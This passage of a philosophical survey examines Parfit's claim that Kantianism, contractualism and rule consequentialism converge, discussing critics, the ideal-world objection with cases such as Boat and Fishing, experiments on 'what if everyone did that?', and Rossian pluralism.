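Parfit does not let a Kantian refuse to will a principle because the acts it allows are wrong. On the Kantian test, an act is wrong because people could not will a principle that allows it, so its wrongness cannot also be their reason for refusing to will the principle. He asks us to set aside our beliefs about which acts are wrong when we apply the test, and to use them only when we decide whether to accept it. This seems fair, since otherwise the test would merely return the beliefs we put in.

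But it is not obvious how much we have to set aside. In Transplant, the young man has a reason not to want the surgeon to kill him without his consent, whether or not he thinks the killing would be wrong. Perhaps everyone has reason to want a code that protects people from this. In *The Kantian argument for consequentialism*, Otsuka (2009) disputes Parfit's claim that the people who choose the principles would lack decisive reasons to choose ones that prohibit harming.

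Parfit accepts that rights can give us reasons. Suppose a poor woman finds a rich man's wallet and gives it to us. The best outcome might be for her to keep it, but his right to the money may give us a stronger reason to look for him, even if we hope not to find him. Parfit thinks that such reasons don't apply when we imagine choosing a code, because nobody violates a right by choosing principles. This is plausible, because we don't kill anyone by willing a code that allows the surgeon to operate.

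The young man's reason is harder to set aside, because it is a reason to care how the surgeon treats him. But the five patients will die if everyone accepts the prohibition, so they have personal reasons against it, and the number of deaths gives them an impartial reason too. To show that they could still rationally will it, a deontologist needs to say that it matters to everyone that people are not killed in this way. If she says that such killings are especially bad, Parfit can count that badness when he works out which code has the best results. If she says instead that each surgeon has an agent-relative reason not to kill, she has not given the patients a reason to choose a rule for surgeons.

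So deontologists who rely on agent-relative reasons find it very hard to include those reasons in the imagined choice. Hooker raises a related worry in *Must Kantian Contractualism and Rule-consequentialism Converge?* (2014). He thinks Parfit seems to equate impartial reasons with agent-neutral ones, and objects that some agent-neutral considerations are not impartial. For example, a principle requiring everyone to make one particular man happy would give everyone the same aim but would hardly be impartial.

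Husain Sarkar, whose book on Parfit is discussed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, objects that Parfit's account of rational willing presupposes consequentialism. The objection would not embarrass Parfit, who says himself that we should expect consequentialist conclusions if we cannot appeal to our beliefs about wrongness, and that anyone who wants to avoid them should not think about morality in a Kantian or contractualist way. A deontologist can accept this advice and reject the first premise. In *Responses*, Parfit (2017) also says that he never claimed that we ought to accept the theory, only that we have strong reasons to, and that we could justifiably reject it if it conflicted too often with our intuitions.

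Transplant may not be such a conflict. Reviewing *On What Matters* in the London Review of Books, Allan Gibbard asked why we would not all agree to a system that gave everyone the best chance of survival, since the young man might have been the one who needed an organ. But if patients would fear surgeons who followed such a system, the code with the best results will forbid the operation, and so will Parfit's test. The test protects the young man for the same reasons as Hooker's theory, and only as long as those reasons hold.

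### Consent, autonomy and Kant

Parfit's book includes commentaries by Susan Wolf, Allen Wood, Barbara Herman and T. M. Scanlon. Wolf objected that Parfit had abandoned the Kantian idea of respect for autonomy, which often forbids us to treat people in ways they do not actually consent to.

She criticized Parfit's reading of Kant's formula of humanity, on which it is wrong to treat people in ways to which they could not rationally consent. In his example, an earthquake has trapped you and a stranger called Black, and rescuers can save either Black's life or your leg. You could rationally consent to their saving Black, so they may do so even if you refuse. That seems right, but a rapist cannot defend himself by saying that his victim could have rationally consented.

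Parfit replies that he never denied this. He thinks that people also have rights not to be treated in certain ways without their actual consent, even if they could rationally have consented. This answers the objection, but he has to add these rights to his principle about rational consent. If he wants to derive them from Kantian contractualism instead, he has to show that the best code would include them.

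Wolf also argued that Parfit's view commits him to rejecting principles that protect people's autonomy. Someone might rationally prefer to live where nobody may sacrifice her for others, even if she is slightly more likely to die there. Parfit can say that if everyone has strong reasons to prefer such a society, it is better in his sense, and the best code will protect autonomy. This is a good reply when the reasons are impartial ones that everyone shares, but it is weaker if each person cares mainly about her own autonomy, since the people who would die because of the protection have a great deal to lose.

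Wood distrusted Parfit's use of artificial cases like the trolley problem. He thought they leave out the rights and entitlements that people have in real situations, and so encourage us to think that only states of affairs have value. Parfit correctly points out that philosophers such as Foot and Thomson have mostly used these cases to argue against consequentialism, but Wood could still be right about what the cases leave out.

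Other critics doubt that the theory has much to do with Kant. Herman's commentary is called "A Mismatch of Methods", and Morgan (2009) argues that Parfit significantly misrepresents Kant. Parfit thinks he has given up part of Kant's view to save the rest. The criticism is serious if the aim is to find out what Kant thought, but it matters less if the aim is to decide whether a Kantian today should accept the revised test. Still, the less of Kant's view the test keeps, the less it shows about Kantian ethics in general.

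### Worlds where moral beliefs do nothing

Parfit suggested that his formula might be the supreme principle of morality. Such a principle would have to be true in every possible world, so Nebel (2012), in *A Counterexample to Parfit’s Rule Consequentialism*, looks for a world where the formula is false.

In the Indifference World, nobody's moral beliefs affect what they do. People may be kind because they enjoy it or fear revenge, but never because they think it right, so things go the same way whatever principles they accept. If no code is best in this world, rule consequentialism forbids nothing, not even murder or torture. Parfit's Kantian test, which says that an act is wrong unless it is permitted by some principle that everyone could will, seems to imply instead that every act is wrong, so the two theories would give opposite answers. If all codes are equally best, people ought to follow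 every principle, including ones that contradict each other.

Most rule consequentialists can reply that this world is impossible, because accepting a rule partly consists in being motivated to follow it. Nebel argues that Parfit cannot give this reply, because Parfit thinks that believing a principle is enough for accepting it and that people can have moral beliefs without being motivated by them at all.

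Parfit gave Nebel two other replies in correspondence. One was that the true principles are those whose acceptance in all possible worlds would make things go best, so we can ignore a world where acceptance makes no difference. Nebel objects that we would then have to consider some very odd worlds to find out how to behave in this one, including a world where everyone tries to do whatever they believe to be wrong. The other reply was that accepting a principle might mean deciding to try to follow it. Nebel answers with Mistakes World, where people who try to follow a principle always end up breaking it. Things would go best there if everyone accepted a principle that required torture for fun, because their attempts to obey it would prevent torture, but torture is surely still wrong there.

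These worlds are very unlike ours, where people's moral beliefs usually influence their behaviour in the expected direction. So Nebel's examples do not show that Parfit's principle gives bad advice to real people, but they make it hard to believe that torture is wrong because of the results of accepting a rule. Nebel suggests choosing principles by the results of following them, not of accepting them. He admits that this brings the theory closer to act consequentialism, and it would also bring back Lyons's argument for collapse.

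### Principles that nobody could reasonably reject

Scanlon's own theory uses a different test. An act is wrong if any principle that allowed it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. The person who rejects a principle has to point to a burden it would impose, and Scanlon compares individual complaints without adding them together.

This restriction is the main difference between his theory and rule consequentialism. Suppose there are only two possible codes, which impose these burdens on four people. The figures are invented.

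| | Ann | Ben | Cal | Dee | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code X | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Code Y | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |

On Scanlon's view, Ann can reasonably reject Code X because nobody has as serious a complaint against Code Y. A rule consequentialist who simply adds up burdens prefers Code X.

Sanford Levy argued in 2013 that contractualism supports rule consequentialism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he supposes that nobody could reasonably reject a code if its total burdens on her are smaller than the total burdens every other code would impose on others. Suppose the choice is between Code X, which would impose a burden of 10 on Ann, and Code Y, which would impose burdens totalling 12 on Ben, Cal and Dee. Ann could not reasonably reject Code X, because her burden is smaller than their total. The argument works if we accept this assumption, but someone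 who became a contractualist because she did not think that small burdens on many people could outweigh a large burden on one has no reason to accept it.

Parfit argues against comparing people's complaints only one at a time. Suppose doctors can give one person twenty more years of life, or give each of a thousand people five more years. If we compare complaints one at a time, the doctors should help the one person. But the thousand would together lose 5,000 years, and Parfit thinks they could reasonably reject a principle that ignored this. He also wants to let people reject a principle because it would make things go much worse, even if nobody could complain of being harmed. An energy policy might greatly lower the quality of life in future centuries, but also change which people are born. Those people could not say that the policy had harmed them, since without it they would never have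 existed.

Both cases are persuasive, since Scanlon's theory does seem to need some way to take account of how many people are affected and to criticise the energy policy. But once Scanlon makes both changes, he has given up much of what made his theory differ from rule consequentialism, so their agreement is not surprising. *Parfit's 'Triple Theory' and its Troubles* (McNaughton and Rawling, 2014) makes this point about the whole project. Parfit takes the convergence of Kantianism, contractualism and rule consequentialism as evidence for his theory, but the more he has to change them, the weaker this evidence becomes.

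Hooker's rule consequentialism and Scanlon's contractualism may have been close already. In *Hooker's rule-consequentialism and Scanlon's contractualism* (2022), Suikkanen argues that they are more similar in structure than philosophers had realised. He finds only one candidate for a deeper difference, and thinks it may not be very significant. Both theories compare whole sets of principles by what would happen if people accepted them, and then judge acts by the chosen set. They don't have to disagree about how to compare burdens either. Hooker gives some priority to the worst off, which helps Ann, and a contractualist who lets numbers count will help Ben, Cal and Dee, so with the right adjustments the two theories may support the same code.

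### One theory or two

Even if Parfit's argument succeeds, and Kantianism and rule consequentialism forbid exactly the same acts, they would still be different theories.

Even if the principles that everyone could rationally will were always the principles with the best results, there would still be a question about which of these facts makes it wrong to break them. Parfit's own work on properties explains why. The phrases "the only even prime number" and "the positive square root of 4" both refer to the number 2, and could not refer to anything else. But Parfit says that, in one useful sense, being the only even prime is different from being the positive square root of 4. McNaughton and Rawling compare the question about wrongness to the one Socrates asks in Plato's *Euthyphro*, whether the gods love pious things because they are pious, or the things are pious because the gods love them.

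Parfit thinks that rule consequentialism is better off with a Kantian foundation, because this helps it answer the charge of incoherence. If all that ultimately matters is how well things go, it is hard to explain why a judge should acquit an innocent man when a conviction would do more good. But if what matters is acting on principles that everyone could rationally choose, a conviction is wrong because it breaks such a principle, and the judge's reason to acquit does not depend on the results of this trial. The good results of the principle matter because they give people reason to choose it.

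If a rule consequentialist accepts Parfit's argument, she keeps her code but gives up the idea that its good results ultimately justify it. A Kantian who accepts it keeps her foundation, but she can no longer work out by reason alone which rules it supports, as Kant thought she could. She has to find out what would happen if everyone accepted each rule, and if people changed enough, she might have to let the surgeon operate.

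## What a rule requires when other people do not follow it

Parfit's Kantian and the rule consequentialist both test a rule by imagining a world where people generally accept it. But they have to act in the actual world, where many people may ignore the rule. A rule that does a lot of good in the imagined world can do harm in the actual one.

Parfit uses pacifism to illustrate the problem. If everyone accepted a rule against ever using violence, there would be hardly any violence. But where some people are violent, a person who follows the rule cannot defend anyone against them. Philosophers call this the ideal-world objection. *The ideal worlds objection* (Rumbold, 2024) lists rule consequentialism, Kant's universal law test and Scanlon's contractualism among the theories that the objection threatens.

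We could amend the rule to "never use violence, unless somebody else does so first, and then defend yourself and others". If everybody complied, nobody would ever be violent first, so this rule would do exactly as well as plain pacifism. But as Parfit pointed out, the same is true of "never use violence, unless somebody else does so first, and then kill as many people as you can", so we cannot tell these rules apart if we look only at full compliance.

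In *Wouldn't it be Nice?*, Podgorski shows that the obvious ways of breaking the tie fail. If we follow the best rules only where they all agree, we get no advice about how to respond to violence, because they disagree about that. If we choose the rule closest to conventional morality, a society with a murderous convention has a duty to be murderous. And if we choose whichever of the tied rules would do the most good in the circumstances, we are back to judging each act by its results.

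### Boat, Fishing and Gremlin

Transplant is a divergence case, where breaking the ideal code would have better results than following it. This is true whatever other surgeons do. In the next three cases, the results depend on how other people behave.

In Hooker's case Boat, ten people fall from the deck of a ship while ten others look on, each of whom could easily throw lifejackets. You throw one and then notice that the other nine are doing nothing. If everyone on deck accepted a rule to throw one lifejacket, everyone in the water would survive, and a more demanding rule would save nobody else. So a rule consequentialist who imagines universal acceptance has to say that you have done enough, although nine people are about to drown and almost everybody will think that you must go on throwing. Kant's universal law test has the same problem. Suppose your maxim is to throw one lifejacket and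 leave the rest to other people, whatever they do. You can will this as a universal law, because if everyone acted on it, nobody would drown. Kant also gives you a duty to help, but only a loose one.

In Fishing, the members of a community use small nets, and everyone catches just enough. If they all bought large boats and nets, the fish would run out. But one large boat would leave plenty for everyone else, and the community would gain if the owner spent the extra income on it. The ideal code seems to forbid using the large boat, because general permission to fish this way would be disastrous. On Korsgaard's reading, Kant's test forbids it too, since a large net would no longer bring in more fish if everyone used one. Suikkanen, who discusses all three cases, thinks that using the larger net is intuitively right, though some people will feel that the owner is taking advantage of everyone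 else's restraint.

The prohibition looks harder to justify if everyone else already has a large boat, because the fish will soon be gone whatever you do. Restraint preserves the fish only if enough people show it, so you would lose income by keeping your small net and save no fish.

In Gremlin, a deliberately absurd case, a gremlin will produce a vast amount of happiness if everyone accepts a moral rule to do a jumping jack at noon. If not everyone accepts the rule and somebody does a jumping jack anyway, everybody gets a mild headache. Most people do not accept it. Rule consequentialism seems to require you to do the jumping jack, and so does Parfit's version of the Kantian test, because everyone has strong reasons to will that everyone accept the rule. Kant's own test, at least on Korsgaard's reading, does not require it, which is surely the right answer. If you refrain in order to spare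 people a headache, your maxim would still achieve its purpose if everybody adopted it.

### Planning for people who do nothing

Hooker assumes a 90% acceptance rate partly to address this problem. In Boat, this means imagining that nine of the ten bystanders accept the rule. The table shows how many of the ten people in the water would survive under three possible rules, assuming that bystanders who do not accept the rule do nothing.

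| Rule | 10 accept it | 9 accept it | 5 accept it | 1 accepts it | Average from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw one lifejacket | 10 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 5.0 |
| Throw one, and another if somebody still needs it | 10 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 7.3 |
| Keep throwing until everyone has one | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9.1 |

If all ten people accept the rule, it makes no difference which rule we choose. At 90% acceptance, one person drowns under the one-lifejacket rule, but a rule to throw at most two saves as many people as a rule to keep throwing, and is less demanding. In Boat, where nobody else is helping, someone who followed the two-lifejacket rule would let eight people drown. So a rule chosen for a fixed acceptance rate prepares people only for roughly the amount of inaction expected at that rate.

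Hooker's answer is the disaster rule. Several deaths would be a disaster and lifejackets are easy to throw, so you must keep throwing. This gives the right result, but only because so much is at stake. If ten suitcases had gone overboard instead and you could easily hook them out, there would be no disaster to prevent. Hooker would then have to rely on the code's general duty to help others, and on your judgment about how far beyond your own share it requires you to go.

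Michael Ridge proposed in 2006 that we instead choose the rules that do best on average across all rates of acceptance. As the last column shows, this method favours throwing lifejackets until everyone has one, and it removes the need to explain why the rate should be 90% and not 89%. But a simple average gives a world where 5% of people accept a rule as much weight as one where 95% do, which also needs a defence.

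Hooker and Fletcher replied to Ridge by defending the fixed rate, focusing on the rules about doing good for others. These rules might differ from others because they can require more of each person when fewer people follow them. If nearly everyone gave to charity, a small donation from each person might be enough. If only 5% gave, each of them would have to give about twenty times as much to raise the same sum. Including worlds where so few people give in the average could produce a very demanding code, even for a society in which most people already do their share.

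Parfit preferred rules that have the best results however many people follow them. The rule to keep throwing meets this standard in the table, if we ignore the burden of teaching it, but we have no reason to expect that any whole moral code will.

The table also assumes that people who do not accept the rule simply stand there. Holly Smith pointed out in 2010 that the value of a code depends on what the minority believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts a minority whose code is almost the same as the majority's with a minority who hold various codes that often clash with it. A society of the second kind has much more need of rules about enforcement and settling conflicts. Pacifism might even do well at 90% acceptance if the remaining 10% used force only to defend people. Podgorski adds that it matters who the minority are. A rule that the richest tenth must give away half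 their income does a great deal of good if the people who reject it are poor, but none if they are the richest tenth themselves. (Hooker and Fletcher avoid this difficulty by applying their rate to each social group.)

Mulgan and Dale Miller choose the code that it would be best to teach to everyone, so they do not need to stipulate what the minority believe. Their approach also fits the idea that a moral code should be public, since a code taught to everyone cannot be secret. But we would still be judging rules by a world unlike our own. If hardly anyone in our society has taught children to rescue strangers, the best code to teach everyone might suit a society with many more helpers than ours has.

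### Worlds nobody can reach alone

Podgorski thinks the defenders of these repairs misdiagnose the problem. On his view, the problem is that the imagined worlds differ from ours in ways that are not up to the person who has to act. The defenders assume instead that these worlds are too good to be realistic, so they imagine worse ones.

He argues for this with imaginary devices called utility landmines. When a particular condition occurs, a goodmine releases enormous benefits and a badmine destroys the universe. Suppose only 10% of people accept a rule to do a jumping jack at noon. A goodmine will go off if at least 80% accept it, and a badmine will go off if anybody does a jumping jack while acceptance is at 10%. A test that evaluates rules at 90% acceptance selects this rule. So does Ridge's average, if the benefits at rates of 80% and above outweigh the catastrophe at 10%. Both theories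 therefore tell us to do the jumping jack, which would destroy the universe.

The disaster rule does not help, because we can stipulate that the goodmine goes off only if people accept the jumping-jack rule without exceptions. Asking which code we should teach does not seem to help either, since we could imagine a goodmine that goes off when schools have taught everyone the rule.

Podgorski also imagines a machine that makes duds, which are mines that nothing you do could set off. He stipulates that your actions also could not burden anyone else with setting them off or avoiding them. Learning that such a mine exists should not affect what you decide to do. But if it would go off in a world where 90% of people accepted some rule, it can change what rule consequentialism requires of you. This objection is harder to dismiss than the exploding universe objection because it does not depend on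 how bad the results are.

Parfit apparently suggested that we should judge rules only by their effects in normal worlds. Podgorski replies that it is unclear what "normal" means, and that his mines example only exaggerates a familiar situation, since universal pacifism also brings benefits that no individual can secure. A rule consequentialist could instead let the results of your own compliance, here and now, override everything else. But then the best rule would always include an exception for your exact circumstances whenever breaking it would do more good, and the theory would collapse in the way Lyons described.

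According to Podgorski, Rawls's theory of justice escapes the objection because Rawls imagines other worlds to judge institutions, not to judge what individuals should do in this one. Rule consequentialists cannot gain this advantage by separating the two questions, because they use their judgment about rules to settle which acts are wrong.

In *Objections to Rule Consequentialism* (2022), Chappell describes a case in which accepting a rule does good but acting on it does none. A demon will torture us all unless we come to approve of torturing puppies. Torturing them would achieve nothing, and there is no reason to do it. One could count only the good that comes from acts the rules lead to, but Chappell thinks that anyone who does this might as well treat rules as rules of thumb.

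Caleb Perl tries to avoid relying on imagined worlds by judging a rule on the actual good and bad results of the acts it classifies as right. Chappell objects that a rule might permit both good acts and terrible ones in a world where people have so far done only the good ones. The rule would then get an excellent score, but the terrible acts would still be wrong.

### Suikkanen's combined theory

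Suikkanen combines act and rule consequentialism by using the ideal code to explain which character traits are virtues, rather than which acts are wrong. His theory uses two rankings of outcomes. An impartial observer, who never acts, ranks them by well-being and other agent-neutral goods, and this ranking determines the ideal code. People who have to act count all the same goods, but for them an outcome is also better, relative to the person acting, if that person brings it about by following a rule of the ideal code in a way that shows a virtue.

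Suikkanen takes his account of virtue from Hooker. To count as a virtue, a trait must be good for people in general in a society whose other members are virtuous, which connects it to the ideal code. It must also be desirable in actual circumstances, both for you and for the people around you. The right act is then the one with the best results according to your own ranking.

In Gremlin, a disposition to do jumping jacks would be very good if everyone shared it, but in fact it only gives people headaches. It is therefore not a virtue, and you have no reason to do the jumping jack. In Boat, doing your fair share may well be a virtue, but saving nine more people matters more than showing it. In Fishing, the benefits of the larger net outweigh the value of showing concern for the environment. But the surgeon in Transplant should not operate, because refusing shows the virtue of treating people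 as ends, and showing that virtue matters more, relative to him, than the lives he could save.

These verdicts depend on the weights. Showing that you do your fair share has to be worth less than nine lives, and the surgeon's refusal has to be worth more than a net four lives. Suikkanen admits that his theory would collapse into act consequentialism if virtue counted for very little, and into rule consequentialism if it counted for a great deal. He would fix the weights by consulting our convictions about cases. This is a fair method, and Hooker also leaves some weights open, such as how much priority to give to the worst off. But if we choose the weights to get the right answers in Boat and Transplant, those answers are not much evidence for the theory.

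Like Portmore's theory, Suikkanen's judges each act by a ranking of outcomes. It avoids the ideal-world objection by giving up the claim that the ideal code determines which acts are wrong, so a rule consequentialist who adopted it would no longer be a rule consequentialist in the usual sense.

### Korsgaard's standards for dealing with wrongdoers

Korsgaard says that Kant's theory requires us to live up to an ideal "regardless of what other persons are doing". Kant himself says that the moral law remains in full force because it commands categorically. Korsgaard developed her two-level theory to answer the complaint that this leaves good people powerless. She borrows Rawls's distinction between ideal theory, which assumes that people will comply with the principles of justice, and nonideal theory, which covers matters such as war and punishment. In the same way, she treats the formula of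 humanity as a strict requirement only until someone like the murderer at the door tries to exploit it.

Hooker has a single code that also covers dealing with wrongdoers, while Korsgaard has a separate standard for dealing with them. Her approach has the advantage of not requiring an estimate of how many wrongdoers there are. But it does not help much with cases like Boat, since the nine idle bystanders are not trying to use you for anything.

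The universal law formula also makes no exception when nobody else is showing restraint. Suppose again that everyone else in the fishing community already has a large boat. The maxim of using a large net to have a better catch every year still fails, because it would defeat its own purpose if everyone adopted it. A Kantian can reply that your maxim is now to catch some fish before they are gone, and that a large net would serve this purpose even if everyone used one. This seems right, but it makes the answer depend on how we describe the maxim.

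Podgorski's mines raise a problem here too. Imagine a device that would make lenders trust everyone, but only if everyone in need made lying promises. It will never go off, because most people keep their word. But the lying promise would still work if everyone in need made one, so there is no practical contradiction. Korsgaard's reading of the formula would therefore permit it, even though the borrower would be cheating the lender exactly as before. A Kantian could insist that a maxim fails only if it would defeat its purpose in every possible world, but then hardly any maxim would fail, because such devices are possible.

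### Experiments on "What if everyone did that?"

Psychologists have tested whether ordinary people judge acts by imagining that everyone is free to do them. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, focused on what they call threshold problems, such as fishing, in which an act harms nobody if a few people do it but harms everybody if many do. In a preliminary study, they asked participants why various acts were wrong. In 77% of responses about threshold problems, participants endorsed the explanation that the outcome would be bad if everyone did that, compared with 20% for the explanation that the act had harmed someone.

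In the main experiment's scenario, twenty people on holiday fish in a lake. A new hook would let each of them catch many more fish. If fewer than three people use it, nothing bad will happen, but if more than seven do, the fish population will collapse by the end of the summer. One of them, John, wants to use the hook and knows that none of the others will. In one version, the others are happy with the fish they have. In another, they would all like to use the hook but have decided not to because they are worried about the fish. John's act has the same results in both versions, but 76% of participants thought it acceptable for him to use the hook when nobody else wanted to, and only 44% when everybody did.

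Participants in the second version may simply have inferred that the community disapproved of the hook. To test this, the researchers told another group that everyone was interested in the hook but committed to traditional fishing, and varied only whether widespread use would destroy the fish. In a further experiment, John runs a tour boat and wants to use a new motor oil, which would kill the fish if many people used it but would not affect his business. The table shows how many participants thought John's act was acceptable in each experiment.

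| What the researchers varied | Harmless if all who were interested did it | Harmful if all who were interested did it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether others wanted the hook | 76% | 44% |
| Whether wide use would destroy the fish | 93% | 51% |
| Whether others wanted the motor oil | 71% | 42% |

Not everyone reasons in this way. When the researchers asked each participant about six different numbers of interested people, 55% always found John's act acceptable and 18% never did. The other 27% changed their answers, mostly around the number at which the fish population would collapse. The researchers had excluded half of the people recruited for this study because they failed control questions. The researchers also told children aged four to eleven about a boy who wants to take a stone from a path for his collection. The children were more likely to say this was okay if no other child wanted a stone.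 But about 79% of those who heard both versions gave the same answer to both, and the researchers advise caution about this result.

The tour boat experiment bears most directly on the choice between Kant and rule consequentialism. In a separate group, 90% said that John would be at least as likely to achieve his goal if everyone used the oil. So his method does not defeat its own purpose, and on Korsgaard's reading the universal law formula permits it. Yet people condemned it about as readily as the hook, apparently because of what would happen to the fishermen. This fits rule consequentialism better, but it also fits contractualism. Levine and colleagues say they cannot tell whether people are asking which rule would be best for everyone or which rule everyone would agree to. The 2025 review *Contractualist Moral Cognition* classifies the question "What if everybody did that?" as a form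 of contractualist reasoning.

The experiments also give some support to judging rules by the results of people accepting them, not just complying with them. Society would collapse if everyone became a dentist, but nobody thinks it wrong to be one. The relevant test is what would happen if everyone felt free to become a dentist, and most people would not want to. Participants likewise seemed to consider how many people would use the hook if they felt free to.

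None of this shows that the people who condemn John are right. In a real fishery, nobody can be sure what the neighbours will do, so it is sensible to refuse permission to everyone. Participants may have judged John out of this habit, even though in the story he knows what his neighbours will do. The researchers excluded people who rejected the story's premises, but a person can accept a premise and still judge out of habit. A Kantian who thinks that reason alone establishes the universal law test need not mind if many people reason differently.

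Hooker has more at stake, because his main argument for rule consequentialism is that it fits our moral convictions. Many people condemn a harmless act when general permission for it would be harmful, which supports his argument. But the participants were divided about the hook, and the 55% who always accepted it gave the answer that act consequentialism gives. The division is also a problem for Suikkanen's claim about what is intuitively right in Fishing, since 56% objected when everyone wanted the hook. However, John was not planning to help the community with his catch, unlike the fisherman in Suikkanen's case. Anyone who tests a moral theory against our convictions about such cases has to decide whose convictions to use.

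## Whether familiar duties need a justification by results

Suppose that a follower of Ross and a rule consequentialist agree about every ordinary case. They accept the same duties, give each the same weight, and forbid the surgeon in Transplant to operate. They can still disagree about why the duties hold. The Rossian thinks that a promise binds because somebody made it, and that no deeper principle explains why promises matter. The rule consequentialist thinks that promises matter because a code that requires people to keep them does more good than one that does not.

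### One principle or seven duties

Hooker argues in *Ross-style Pluralism versus Rule-consequentialism* (1996) that rule consequentialism is better than Ross's pluralism because it explains the duties that Ross merely lists. In *Rag-bags, Disputes and Moral Pluralism* (1999), Gaut defends Ross against two of Hooker's complaints: that the list is a rag-bag with nothing to unify it, and that it gives people no way to settle disputes when their intuitions conflict.

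Gaut thinks that a general procedure of rational justification can tie the duties together without any further moral principle. Historians similarly accept many separate claims about the past because each survives the same scrutiny, without expecting them all to follow from a single fact. Comparing cases can also advance disputes, such as the one over voluntary euthanasia, which Hooker had discussed. Suppose someone opposes it on the ground that we have a duty not to injure people physically. Gaut replies that uncontroversial cases show that there is no such unqualified duty. For example, a surgeon who cuts a patient open with her consent does nothing wrong. The opponent may have other objections, but can no longer rely on this one.

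McNaughton and Rawling add that justification has to stop somewhere. Consequentialists cannot explain why only value matters in the end, just as Ross cannot explain why promises create duties. Hooker can reply that his theory leaves only one principle unexplained, while Ross's leaves seven.

Stratton-Lake, in *Recalcitrant Pluralism*, argues that this gain in simplicity creates complications elsewhere. Suppose I promise Nora that I will visit her brother in hospital. On Ross's view, my promise explains why I ought to go and is also a reason for me to go. If I am a decent person, it will motivate me to go. If I stay at home, it gives Nora a reason to resent me, even though her brother is the one who misses the visit. Anyone who reduces all duties to one principle has to find a single feature that plays all four roles for every duty, and Stratton-Lake thinks no feature can.

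His main target is act consequentialism. He borrows a case from H. A. Prichard, an early twentieth-century British philosopher, in which a landslide injures everyone in a village except one man, who can find food and shelter for only one other person. A consequentialist can agree that the man should help his father before a stranger, by counting a son's help to his father as good in itself. But if the man helps the stranger, his father will not resent him for failing to bring about the best state of affairs.

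It would be equally strange for Nora to resent me because the code with the best results required a visit, but a rule consequentialist does not have to say that she does. A driver stops because the light is red, and a red light is a reason to stop because rules about traffic lights prevent collisions. A pedestrian who jumps out of the way can complain simply that the driver went through a red light. In the same way, my promise can do all four jobs, and the results of the code can explain why promises do them.

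This is a good answer to Stratton-Lake, but it weakens Hooker's appeal to simplicity. The rule consequentialist now accepts all of Ross's kinds of reason and a principle as well, so the principle must contribute something that those reasons do not.

In *Why One Basic Principle?*, Brand-Ballard (2007) defends Hooker's view that having one principle makes rule consequentialism the better theory, against Stratton-Lake, Phillip Montague and Alan Thomas. According to Brand-Ballard, the advantage appears mainly when we have to decide whether our basic duties support some further duty. For example, to decide whether we have a duty not to publish photographs of strangers without asking them, a Rossian has to consider whether publishing a photograph injures the stranger or breaks some implicit promise, and how much each consideration counts. A rule consequentialist only has to ask whether teaching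 people this duty would do more good than harm.

Brand-Ballard argues that Rossians cannot easily dismiss this advantage, because they claim a similar one over philosophers who reject general principles altogether. He also suggests that it would be odd if general scientific principles became unreliable exactly where we can no longer observe, and that perhaps it would also be odd if moral principles became unreliable where we no longer have intuitions.

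Several principles fit the clear cases, including Scanlon's, which may give a different answer about the photographs. Hooker's question may also be hard to answer. If codes with and without the duty look equally good, his tie-breaking rule favours the one closer to conventional morality, which may be unsettled on the matter. To find out whether Hooker's principle helps answer moral questions, philosophers would have to apply it to new ones and see whether people who had doubted its answers came to accept them on reflection more often than they came to accept the answers of Rossians.

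### Fear of surgeons

The rule consequentialist forbids the operation in Transplant because people would be afraid of doctors who killed patients for their organs. This may seem the wrong reason, since other patients' fear matters much less than the young man's death, and he comes into the explanation only as one of many people who might be afraid. As with traffic lights, the reply is that the surgeon's reason not to operate is the man's refusal, and the fear explains why the code gives that refusal so much weight.

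It is less clear that the fear can explain this. Suppose that in a population of 100,000, fifty people will die this year unless they get new organs, and doctors can save all fifty by killing ten healthy people. If the doctors do this, each person's chance of dying in one of these two ways falls from 50 in 100,000 to 10 in 100,000, so anyone who becomes more afraid is more afraid of a smaller risk. If this fear is a mistake, better information might remove it, and the case for the prohibition would then fail. If people have good reason to mind being killed by a surgeon more than dying of an illness, that reason seems very similar to the deontologist's.

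The rule consequentialist can escape this dilemma, because each healthy person would have reason to stay away from hospitals. Staying away removes the risk that a surgeon will kill him, and he can still go and get an organ if he later needs one. The killings save a net forty lives, so if more than forty people die because they missed their check-ups, the arrangement does more harm than good. This explanation assumes only that people want to live, not that killing them is wrong.

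But the rule consequentialist's explanation depends on people being able to avoid the risk. In 1975 the philosopher John Harris imagined a "survival lottery", in which a computer picks donors at random from the whole population, so nobody could escape by avoiding doctors. Suppose also that nobody can rig the lottery, people look after their health as carefully as before, and everyone has grown up with the scheme and worries about it no more than about traffic. The rule consequentialist then loses that explanation, and unless she can find another bad effect, the ideal code will let the surgeon kill the young man if the computer picks him.

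She can reply that nobody lives in such a world, but she used fear to explain why the operation is wrong in ours. We can test the claim that dirty water caused an outbreak by cleaning the water. Similarly, if the operation would still be wrong without the fear, fear was not the whole explanation.

Psychologists could ask one group of people about an ordinary hospital and another about the lottery. Hooker's theory implies that the operation is much easier to justify in the second case. If people condemned it just as strongly in both cases, his claim that the theory fits our convictions would be weaker. But this would be evidence only of what people believe, and a defender of the lottery could still say they are wrong.

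### Demons and angels

The lottery illustrates the general objection that rule consequentialism makes all our duties depend on facts that could have been different. This is why McNaughton and Rawling call the rule consequentialist's constraints ersatz. They suggest that a Kantian or contractualist theory might also be ersatz deontology if the considerations behind its constraints held only in some possible worlds. Others who have pressed the objection include Gaut, Montague and Suikkanen, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

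In *A Dilemma for Rule-Consequentialism*, Suikkanen asks whether the code that was best before or the one that is best now determines what is wrong when circumstances change. He argues that both answers are unacceptable.

Suppose the old code still applies when an evil demon starts interfering with promises, so that keeping a promise leaves the person it was made to slightly worse off than breaking it would. The harm is too small to trigger the disaster rule, so people must go on keeping promises that do nobody any good. Suppose instead that the new code applies when an angel starts compensating the victims of sadists, so that each victim ends up slightly better off overall. More sadism now means more well-being, so the best code would publicly allow people to hurt others against their will for fun. Suikkanen thinks that breaking promises would not be wrong in the demon's world, but that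 sadism would still be wrong in the angel's.

He argues that Rossians can accept both verdicts. In the demon's world, the duty not to injure people outweighs the duty to keep promises, which has lost much of its strength. In the angel's world, a separate duty forbids seeking one's own pleasure in other people's pain. A rule consequentialist who applies the old code cannot say the same about promises, because that code still has the weights that were best before the demon came, when a promise outweighed a slight harm.

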